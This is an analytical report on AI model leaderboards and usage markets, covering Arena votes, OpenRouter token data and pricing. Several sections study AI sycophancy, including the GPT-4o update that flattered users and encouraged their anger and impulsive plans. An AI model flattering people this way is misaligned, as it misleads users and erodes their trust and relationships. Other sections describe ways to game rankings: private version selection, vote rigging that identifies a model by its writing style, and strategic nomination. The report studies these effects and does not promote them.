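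Some prompts give voters almost nothing to judge except style. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found that more than 1,000 prompts in a set of 135,634 Arena votes contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies often barely differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across the whole set. Jung and colleagues consider these choices arbitrary, in which case they add noise without favouring any model. But if voters consistently prefer the warmer greeting, their votes favour the warmer model. Greetings are less than 1% of the votes, too few to move the ranking much, but the same preference may affect the outcome whenever two answers are about equally good.

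### Flattery

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can do more harm than stylistic choices such as emoji because it changes the content of the answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it was in 11 models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided they were. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models are from GPT-4o's generation, so the rate may be different today.

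The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, each participant imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from the same forum, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of a model set up either to take their side or to challenge them.

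The table gives the estimated effect of the approving version on ratings from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
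| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also had more confidence in the model's ability, although its advice in the first two experiments contradicted the forum's verdict. In this setting, people took agreement as a sign of competence. Some described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

The first experiment also varied tone, with some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Approval made a significant difference to rated quality, but tone did not. A correction that counts emoji and cheerful phrases would therefore miss this kind of flattery. In the second experiment, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it higher than those who thought an AI had, but flattery raised ratings in both groups.

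Unlike voters in a blind vote, participants in these experiments each saw only one kind of reply. Someone who sees approval next to criticism might recognise the flattery, or might enjoy it even more. There was also no neutral reply, so the effect may come partly from disliking criticism. Whether people like flattery or dislike criticism, their reaction would reward a developer for making its model more agreeable. In the third experiment nobody knew who had been at fault, and some of the people the model supported may have been in the right. Participants said they were more likely to return, but Cheng and colleagues didn't track whether they did.

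### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

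Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. These tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

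Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it relied on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. It flattered people, but also encouraged their doubts, their anger and their impulsive plans. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said the behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence.

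OpenAI published no figures from the A/B tests and made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. But the tests failed as a check on quality, because the updated model did well in them and OpenAI soon judged it unfit for use. Users did notice the problem after the full launch, and their feedback was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. The small test group may have missed it, or the A/B tests may not have measured the right thing.

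OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour stop a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. In a separate account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would give more to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people eventually discover that a model gave them bad advice. But if a model advises someone against apologising to a friend, that person may never learn that an apology would have worked, and may remain satisfied with the model. Testing directly for sycophancy seems safer because the result doesn't depend on users noticing the harm.

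### Usefulness and capability

Style can reasonably count in a model's favour. A correct explanation does little for a student who can't follow it, and a traveller comparing five hotels may find a table more useful than five paragraphs. Caoui counts improvements in tone and format as real benefits to users, and they often are. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use has no reason to want a ranking that ignores how clear and pleasant the chatbot is.

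Judging what a model can do requires separating its abilities from its default style. If a terse model can produce an equally good table when asked, the votes it lost by not offering one reflect its default style, but if it still can't explain something clearly after the user asks for a simpler version, the votes it lost reflect a real weakness. Arena votes are rarely enough to tell these cases apart, because conversations in Caoui's data averaged only 1.3 exchanges, so most voters never asked for anything different.

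Developers can change some of these habits without retraining the model. OpenAI substantially reduced GPT-4o's flattery over a weekend by rewriting its instructions. Caoui notes that instructions have less influence on traits formed deeper in training. Still, two models can differ greatly in style but have nearly the same abilities.

Flattery can raise a model's ratings without making it more capable or useful. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to write to the other person in a dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Readers of the approving reply were happier with the advice but less likely to repair the relationship.

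Arena votes are probably a better guide to capability than the thumbs ratings in an ordinary chatbot, where more people ask for advice and fewer can tell whether it was right. Mathematics and coding, where users can check answers more easily, made up 21% of the English-language prompts in Caoui's Arena data, compared with about 8% of ChatGPT conversations. Arena also attracts many engineers and researchers, who can judge technical answers better than most people.

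## How preference rankings can be manipulated

Voters who favour long or flattering answers skew a ranking unintentionally, but developers and outsiders can also skew one on purpose. Researchers have documented developers testing many private versions of a model on the live Arena site and publishing only the best. They have studied vote rigging, in which people vote dishonestly to help a model, through simulations that add fake votes to old data, so it is less certain how well rigging would work on the real site.

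### Private tests before a launch

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena using records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models in the ranking, and they started investigating because Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters unusually rarely.

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under invented names. Developers did not have to publish the scores from these tests, so a company could test many versions and release the one that voters liked best. By late April 2025, Arena had counted more than 300 such tests. Singh and colleagues sampled comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out who had made the models with invented names. Meta had 27 such models in March alone, just before it launched Llama 4, and Google had 10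 over the three months. Adding Arena's separate ranking for models that read images brings Meta's total to 43. Reka, a small company, had one, and universities had none.

Companies may have been testing several versions of a model at once before the sample begins. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it a day later with another version. Singh and colleagues think a company would be unlikely to regain first place that quickly without testing several versions at once.

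Arena answered the audit point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The audit had accused it of having an "unstated policy" on private tests, and Arena replied that its rules had been public for over a year. The policy published in March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024) does describe anonymous tests, private results and a developer's right to withdraw a model. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in its next policy that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the old one had left this unclear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* still called the testing undisclosed in its abstract when it appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025.

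Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could submit as many models as Arena's system had room for. It said it had tested nine models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. However, some of Cohere's tests were the auditors' own experiments, and the policy does little to help a university that doesn't know about it.

### Choosing the best of many versions

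Private testing can raise a model's published score even when no version is better than the others. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest score. Chance in the votes moves each score away from the true one, typically by 10 points (the standard error). The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 15 points, above the true score. In November 2026, 15 points was more than half the gap between first and tenth place in Arena's text ranking.

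A standard error of 10 points means a margin of error of about 20 points. In that ranking, a model with 4,262 votes had a margin of 10 points, so a model with about 1,000 votes should have a margin of 20. Arena's current minimum for a private test is 1,000 votes.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess with about 1,000 votes each | Expected excess with about 4,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
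| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Arena's estimate, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fits this arithmetic. The audit by Singh and colleagues reports much larger gains, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures came from a simulation in which the auditors chose the spread of scores. The objection is fair, because a 100-point gain from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than luck in the votes would produce. Scores could be spread that widely if the versions really differed, but then most of the gain would be real in the sense that voters would really prefer the chosen version.

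The excess also shrinks as new votes come in. If Arena keeps the 1,000 test votes and adds 2,000 new ones after the launch, the expected excess falls from 15 points to 5, because the new votes weren't used to make the choice. But the developer may already have announced the model's rank by then.

Real versions are seldom equally good. If the true scores of the ten versions also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's measured score will be about 22 points above the average, with about 11 points due to luck and 11 to a real difference. Arena sees selecting for the real difference as a benefit, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." That is reasonable if the best model is the one people most enjoy using, but the difference is weaker evidence of capability, because picking from 27 versions by votes rewards whatever sways voters, including tone and length.

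Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was noise because the margins of error overlapped. Arena was right, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, but a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. Publishing the better score of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is slightly larger than noise would usually produce, so some of it is probably real.

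### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Arena showed some models more often than others. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, while the highest figure for Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use, and that the largest companies often have several of them. Extra votes don't by themselves raise a model's score.

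A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that users send to the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer has to rely on public data or ask Arena for up to 20% of the relevant conversations. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own as 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the audit's covers only fully open-source models, a stricter category than open-weight. The audit's 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

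Arena data could help a developer prepare for future votes, because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. To estimate how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of a small Llama model.

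| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against the Llama model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI rather than human voters, so the result doesn't show that a developer could make the same gain on Arena itself. The same gain in real votes would be worth about 200 points, and the experiment is poor evidence for an effect that large. It does show that training on Arena's prompts improves performance on other Arena prompts.

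Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the training did not make the model better in general. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because 1,300 steps of chat training would probably change a model's store of facts very little. The model may really have become better at the kinds of requests that Arena's users make, which would be a narrow gain in capability.

The audit also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones. A retired model keeps a score based on older prompts, but the mix of prompts has changed over time. For example, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model was good at Russian but retired early, its score would understate how well it would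 do now. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model while the mix of tasks shifted was enough to change the order of the others.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with second place in Arena's text ranking. The ranked model was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version from the one Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and added the released version to the site, where it ranked about 32nd.

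Luck can't explain a drop of 30 places. People did prefer the experimental model's answers, but the high rank belonged to a model they couldn't get. Style accounts for some of that model's appeal, since its rank fell when Arena corrected for emoji and tone. The two versions may also have differed in ability, so we can't attribute the whole drop to style. Even so, the case shows how far a developer can move a model in the ranking by tuning it for voters, which checks for fake votes wouldn't detect.

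### What Arena changed

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, requires a developer that publishes a score before launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena can't inspect the parameters of closed models, so it still has to rely on the developer's confirmation or compare the models' answers.

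Arena now labels a score "preliminary" if it is based on votes from before the launch, and keeps the label until enough new votes arrive. The policy does not specify how many are enough. This rule is stricter than the one Arena planned in its reply to the audit, which would have applied such a label only when a developer tested more than ten models at once. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, and it reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores.

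Arena's policy omits two of the main recommendations from the audit by Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for instance to three. Developers may still test as many versions as Arena has room for, see the results in private and withdraw the models they don't like. The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model follows, for the tests of their public models. This mattered because instructions can quickly change a model's tone. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, drops the sentence allowing this.

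### Simulated vote rigging

To rig votes, an attacker must know which model wrote which answer. Arena hides the names, but models have recognisable writing styles. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simple program, using little more than counts of the words in an answer, could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. The attacker could then vote for that model whenever it appeared.

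The study used past votes to simulate how many dishonest votes it would take to change the rankings of the top models of 2024. The attacker votes only when the program detects the target model, so most prompts produce no vote.

| Model | Simulated move | Dishonest votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
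| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The manipulation requires few votes but many prompts. If a site allowed each account 100 prompts a day, sending 45,000 prompts would take 450 accounts one day, or one account 450 days.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) looked for a more efficient method. With more than 190 models on the site, a given model appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. But Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the target. If model B ranks just above the target, extra votes for model C over B can lower B's score enough for the target to pass it.

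In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of new dishonest votes. In a longer run, one small Microsoft model rose 15 places, compared with one place under normal voting. The hundreds include every comparison the attacker takes part in, so they should be compared with the 45,000 prompts in the table, not the 696 votes. Their method therefore needs far fewer comparisons, but the attacker must be able to recognise every model on the site, not just one.

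Neither attack had to get past Arena's live defences. Before the study by Huang and colleagues, Arena had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for suspicious users. It also discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name. Working with the researchers, it began adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. Two of Arena's founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, co-wrote the study. Arena said in a January 2025 note that it knew of no attempt to rig the ranking, but a careful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

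Private testing is also safer for a developer than rigging, because Arena permits it and it requires no fake accounts or dishonest votes that could cause a scandal.

### Rigging without false votes

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studies two further strategies in which every vote can be sincere. It uses a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and allows the attacker up to 10,000 extra votes or prompts.

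One strategy, called strategic nomination, adds copies of another model that makes the target look good. Ten copies moved one model from 19th place to 4th, although most gained between one and seven places. The other, strategic prompting, asks more questions of a kind the target handles well, such as questions in a particular language. It moved models up by as much as 15 places, and 500 extra prompts were enough to move some models. The study also simulated dishonest voting, which raised models by up to 20 places with a slow method and 15 with a quick one.

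Nomination and prompting together lifted one model by 45 places in the list of 55. That was an extreme case, since only nine models gained more than ten places. The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of models with similar scores, because a gain of a few points moved them up many places.

### The Borda count

Nomination works because Arena's method resembles the Borda count, a voting system in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. Arena's Bradley-Terry fit matches each model's total wins, so if every pair of models meets equally often, ordering the models by score is the same as ordering them by wins, which is a Borda count. Fleisig and colleagues expected Arena's ranking to share the Borda count's known weaknesses, and it did.

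Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer model B to model A, and someone then adds model C. The 60 voters rank the three models B, A, C, and the other 40 rank them A, C, B.

| Model | Borda points before C is added | Borda points after | Harmonic points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 140 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 120 | 73 |
| C | not in the ranking | 40 | 40 |

Adding Model C puts Model A in the lead, although most voters still prefer Model B to A and nobody has changed their mind about those two. Forty voters prefer C to B but none prefer it to A, so A ends up with more wins than B.

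Rankings can shift without any cheating, because a model's rank depends partly on which other models are in the list. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time from the real data and re-ranked the rest. The presence of a single family, such as Anthropic's Claude models, could shift another model by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some but not all of these shifts.

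The table's last column shows one proposed defence, the harmonic version of the Borda count, which gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. Adding candidates near the bottom of a voter's list then matters less, and in this example B stays ahead. In the Pacific, Kiribati uses the ordinary count in elections and Nauru uses the harmonic one. Political scientists have found strategic voting and nomination in both countries, but the tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru.

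Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea to Arena's method by giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. The largest gain from nomination fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The change limits the worst cases but still allows small manipulations.

One proposed defense against strategic prompting is to group similar prompts and give each group a fixed weight, so that many questions in one language can't dominate the result. To counter dishonest voting, a site could require verified accounts and look for people whose votes always help the same model. It could also limit how many comparisons a person can view without voting, because an attacker has to skip many of them while waiting for the target model to appear. A large group that mixed honest and dishonest votes would still be hard to detect.

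### How far the simulations apply

An attacker would probably gain less on Arena's main text ranking than in Fleisig and colleagues' study. In the study, moving a model by two or three places took up to 2% of the votes, and the number of votes required grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The main text ranking had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, so 2% would be about 185,000. Arena's smaller rankings are easier to manipulate, because some have only about as many votes as the study's dataset.

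The main results for dishonest voting also assume that the attacker can identify the models. In the study's tests, the identification methods were right more than 80% of the time for open-weight models but only about 40% to 50% of the time for closed models, which hold most of the top places in the ranking.

The prompting results may be partly due to chance. The researchers picked the language in which a model ranked highest, including languages with as few as 20 comparisons, and then added copies of those comparisons. A model can do well in 20 comparisons by chance, and copying them repeats that result, whereas a real attacker's new prompts would not. Chance can't explain the whole effect, because sorting the prompts into much broader categories, such as mathematics and creative work, still produced gains of up to 14 places.

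For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not test these attacks on the live site. Their simulations show that Arena's scoring method is vulnerable, but not how often its other defences would stop an attack or whether anyone has carried one out.

### Arena's customers

The reward for a high rank has grown along with Arena's influence. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. Arena now also earns money from the companies it ranks. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company, LMArena, in 2025. That September, it began selling evaluations based on its users' feedback to AI developers and other businesses.

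Constantin's (2026) *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* reports that those sales reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. The figure is recent sales scaled up to a year, since customers pay for what they use and have not committed to future spending. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly three times its valuation in May 2025. Preqin's *Arena*, a profile by a company that tracks private investment, lists another $200 million raised in October.

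Arena is paid by AI developers whose models it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. A large developer that disliked its results could take its spending elsewhere at short notice. But Arena's evaluations are worth buying only if people trust its rankings, so openly favouring a customer would damage its business. The audit can't show which pressure is stronger, because its data end before Arena had a paid product, and none of the later studies tests whether paying customers rank higher than they should.

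A leaderboard operator can favour a customer without changing any scores. Arena sells detailed information about what its users like, which developers can use to tune their models for those users. Richer companies can buy more of this information. The customer's model would then rank higher through honest votes, whether or not it was more capable.

Arena's stated safeguards mostly concern the scores. In June 2025 LMArena promised to treat all models the same and rank only those the public can use. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or keep the score private. Arena has also published the code that computes the ranking, logs changes to its methods and funds independent research on AI evaluation. Outsiders can therefore check the method, but Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so they can't recompute the full ranking or see how many private versions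 each customer tried.

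## Token use and prices across competing models

Companies that build software on AI models pay for every token, so unlike Arena voters, who vote for free, they have to decide whether a better answer is worth more money. Much of the public evidence on what they choose comes from OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models through a single API.

### Whose choices OpenRouter records

OpenRouter customers buy credits, pay a 5.5% fee on them, and can then send requests to any model on the site. They can try a rival model with only a small change to their code. For each request, OpenRouter records the model, the company that hosted it, the number of tokens and the cost. It also sorts about 0.25% of requests by topic, all from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount.

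Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used OpenRouter's internal records from January 2024 to April 2026 to study how AI use relates to share prices. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens. In May 2026 it was processing about 100 trillion tokens a month, compared with 3.2 quadrillion reported by Google alone and their estimate of 5 to 7 quadrillion worldwide. The other 98% may look quite different, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers of apps and websites, many at young companies. The data leave out people who use a chatbot on its maker's own site, companies that buy directly from an AI developer, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

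Token counts also give heavy customers far more weight than light ones. The median account was active on three days and used 289,000 tokens. The mean was 15.9 million, 55 times the median, even after Borri and colleagues capped the most extreme values. A ranking by tokens therefore mostly reflects which models the heaviest customers use, and one such customer may be an app that picks a model for thousands of its own users.

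### What buyers pay for higher scores

The fullest study of this market is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). It combines prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website with Microsoft's records of companies that use models through Azure, its cloud service. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft and one works for Amazon, both of which sell access to models. The study measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks into a score out of 100.

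Across 152 models, each extra point on the index was associated with a 3.9% higher price for input tokens, so a model 19 points ahead of another would cost about twice as much. But sellers set these prices, and a high price shows what buyers value only if they pay it. The index alone explained only 10% of the variation in prices. Models with the same score could differ in price by a factor of 100, partly because closed models cost far more than open-weight ones.

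In the 30 days to 6 December 2025, the models that people used for programming had an average score of 51. The average was 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. We would expect this pattern if customers paid for capability only where it helps. However, none of the eight benchmarks behind these scores tests translation. A model that scores 32 could still translate very well, so the low average doesn't prove that people who translate with AI accept weak models.

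Customers working on search engine optimisation, which means getting web pages to rank higher in search results, paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens. Translation customers paid $0.17 and legal customers $0.16. Demirer and colleagues describe search optimisation as high-stakes work, but a legal mistake can surely cost more than a badly ranked web page. Perhaps law firms with serious work buy their models elsewhere, or legal users send such long documents that a low price per token matters more to them. Either way, the price people pay per token is a poor guide to how much accuracy matters in their work.

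Most tokens came from models well below the frontier. The median token in December 2025 came from a model that scored 44, up from 30 in January. Nine in ten tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less, although the best model available scored over 70. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses the extra capability isn't worth the extra price. If they are right, a popular model is one that is good enough for common tasks, and its popularity is weak evidence of how it compares with the best model.

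### When a new model replaces an old one

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability. Successive models from one company are easier to compare, especially if the price stays the same. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, immediately fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, which cost the same as 3.7, displaced it in the same way a few months later, though 3.7 kept a substantial number of users.

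Capability is the obvious reason to switch when the maker and the price are the same, but Demirer and colleagues can't rule out two other explanations. Something else may have happened in the same week, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, or customers may have had to move because the old model was going away. Customers who moved within days also had little time to test the new model, so they probably relied on Anthropic's reputation and published scores. Their choice shows that they expected 3.7 to be better, and only later use could show whether they were right.

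The launch barely affected use of rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many customers seem to choose a company or a price range first, then take the best model within it. If they had just moved to the most capable model, some of the rivals' customers should have switched too. Other launches attracted new use without reducing use of existing models. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, total use on OpenRouter grew by about as much as use of the new model did.

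Customers can also keep using an old version of a model after a better one comes out. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), researchers at a Chinese company that routes requests between hosts found continuing demand for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B after the release of newer Qwen models. The researchers suggest that companies keep a version after testing it and tuning their prompts to it. If so, token counts partly reflect which model was best when customers last ran their tests.

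### Why price seems to matter so little

Cheaper models on OpenRouter get only slightly more use than expensive ones. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, compared each model's total use with the average price customers actually paid for it. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This is a price elasticity (the percentage change in use for a 1% change in price) of about −0.06. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that many customers will pay for quality and that makers of leading models can charge high prices without losing much business.

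Demirer and colleagues got a very different answer by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. They left out closed models because these cost nearly the same from every host. Their preferred estimate is a price elasticity of −1.11, so a host with a 10% lower price gets about 11% more use.

Differences in quality can explain how both results could be true. Suppose that doubling a model's price always halves its use, and three models differ in how attractive they are to customers:

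| Model | Use if it cost $1 | Actual price | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $1 | 100 |
| B | 200 | $2 | 100 |
| C | 400 | $4 | 100 |

If model B's maker doubled its price to $4, B's use would fall to 50. Makers of better models can charge more, and the higher price cancels out those models' advantage in use. All three models therefore get the same use, so the last two columns alone would wrongly suggest that price has no effect.

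In general, if θ is the logarithm of the use that a model would get at a price of $1, and ε is how strongly a higher price reduces use, then

log(use) = θ − ε × log(price)

and a comparison across models that leaves out θ gives a slope of

−ε + Cov(θ, log price) / Var(log price)

The second term is the slope from regressing attractiveness on price. With ε at 1.11 and an observed slope of −0.06, this term must be about 1.05, so a model that costs 1% more would have to be attractive enough to get about 1.05% more use at equal prices.

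That would make price a good guide to what customers find attractive, which may or may not be capability. A trusted brand, reliable service and default placement in a popular app all raise θ. The two elasticities also measure different things. Customers can easily switch between hosts of the same model, so price should affect their choice of host more than their choice of model, even if all models were equally good.

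The estimate of −1.11 has a bigger problem. Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with OpenRouter's internal records, which are more detailed than the figures on its website.

| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity in Demirer and colleagues | Elasticity in Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 | −1.17 |
| The model on each date, and each host's usual level of use | −1.11 | +0.28 |

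The two studies agree closely in the first two rows. In both, price appears to have a much larger effect when the comparison is within a model, as the quality explanation predicts. The last row covers whether a host gains customers when its price falls relative to other hosts of the same model. Borri and colleagues find no significant effect. Their uncertainty range, roughly −0.4 to +1.0, excludes the other study's estimate of −1.11, so a lack of data doesn't explain the disagreement. Hosts may raise prices when demand is strong, which would hide some of customers' response to price, but this should affect both studies.

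Even the second row may not describe people's choices, because OpenRouter picks a host automatically, partly by price, unless the customer names one. Demirer and colleagues note that some of the price sensitivity they measure may therefore come from OpenRouter's software.

Li and colleagues found that hosts of the same model varied more in speed, maximum text length and error handling than in price. Answer quality can also differ, for instance if a host compresses the model to save money. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) points out that customers can see a host's price and speed in advance but have to test the quality of its answers. A cheap host with worse answers could therefore attract a lot of use until its customers noticed.

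### Do benchmark scores predict use?

*Smartest isn't most used* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a website of automated statistical analyses, compared models' scores on the Intelligence Index with the number of tokens they processed on OpenRouter in October 2026. It found no relationship between the two. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 58.4, but ranked fifth in use, with 26.9 trillion tokens. GPT-6 Astra ranked second on the index and 20th of 26 in use. The most used model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 27.8 and processed 55.1 trillion tokens.

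The analysis covers only 26 models, too few to estimate the strength of the relationship precisely. Its central estimate is that ten extra points on the index are associated with 14% less use, but the margin of error runs from half as much use to about one and a half times as much. After The Stochastic Parrot adjusted for price, the estimate became 25% more use, with a range from about half as much to more than three times as much. Because that range includes a tripling of use, the result isn't good evidence that scores don't matter.

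The choice of models is a more serious problem. Artificial Analysis had scores for 36 models on OpenRouter, and the analysis kept only the 26 that had ranked among the 50 most used on at least one day. A weak model can get into the top 50 only if it has some other advantage, such as a low price. A strong one can get there without it. Suppose that being strong and being cheap each multiply a model's use by ten, and that the cutoff is 5 trillion tokens:

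| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Included? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and cheap | 100 | Yes |
| Strong and expensive | 10 | Yes |
| Weak and cheap | 10 | Yes |
| Weak and expensive | 1 | No |

Among all four models, strength raises use tenfold. After the cutoff removes the last one, the strong models' average use, calculated on the analysis's logarithmic scale, is only about three times that of the remaining weak model. Adjusting for price would recover the tenfold difference in this example, because it compares the two cheap models with each other. It can't correct the real data if weak models also remain in the data because of unmeasured factors, such as being the default in an app.

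Some scores may not match the use they are paired with. The lowest-scoring entry is "Kimi K3 (Low)", which appears to be Kimi K3 run at a low effort setting. If its 8.5 trillion tokens include use at higher settings, the score understates the model's capability for some of that use.

Demirer and colleagues' data, which have no top-50 cutoff, suggest a weak positive relationship between capability and use. In late 2025, the median model released in the previous six months scored a little over 40, and the median token went to a model that scored 44. Customers' choices followed capability more closely within programming and between successive Claude models. This fits Caoui's finding that people favoured higher-scoring models in blind votes, where price plays no part. A better test would include every model on offer, compare models at similar prices, and look at one type of work at a time. The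 records that Borri and colleagues used could probably support such a test.

### Tokens, dollars and users

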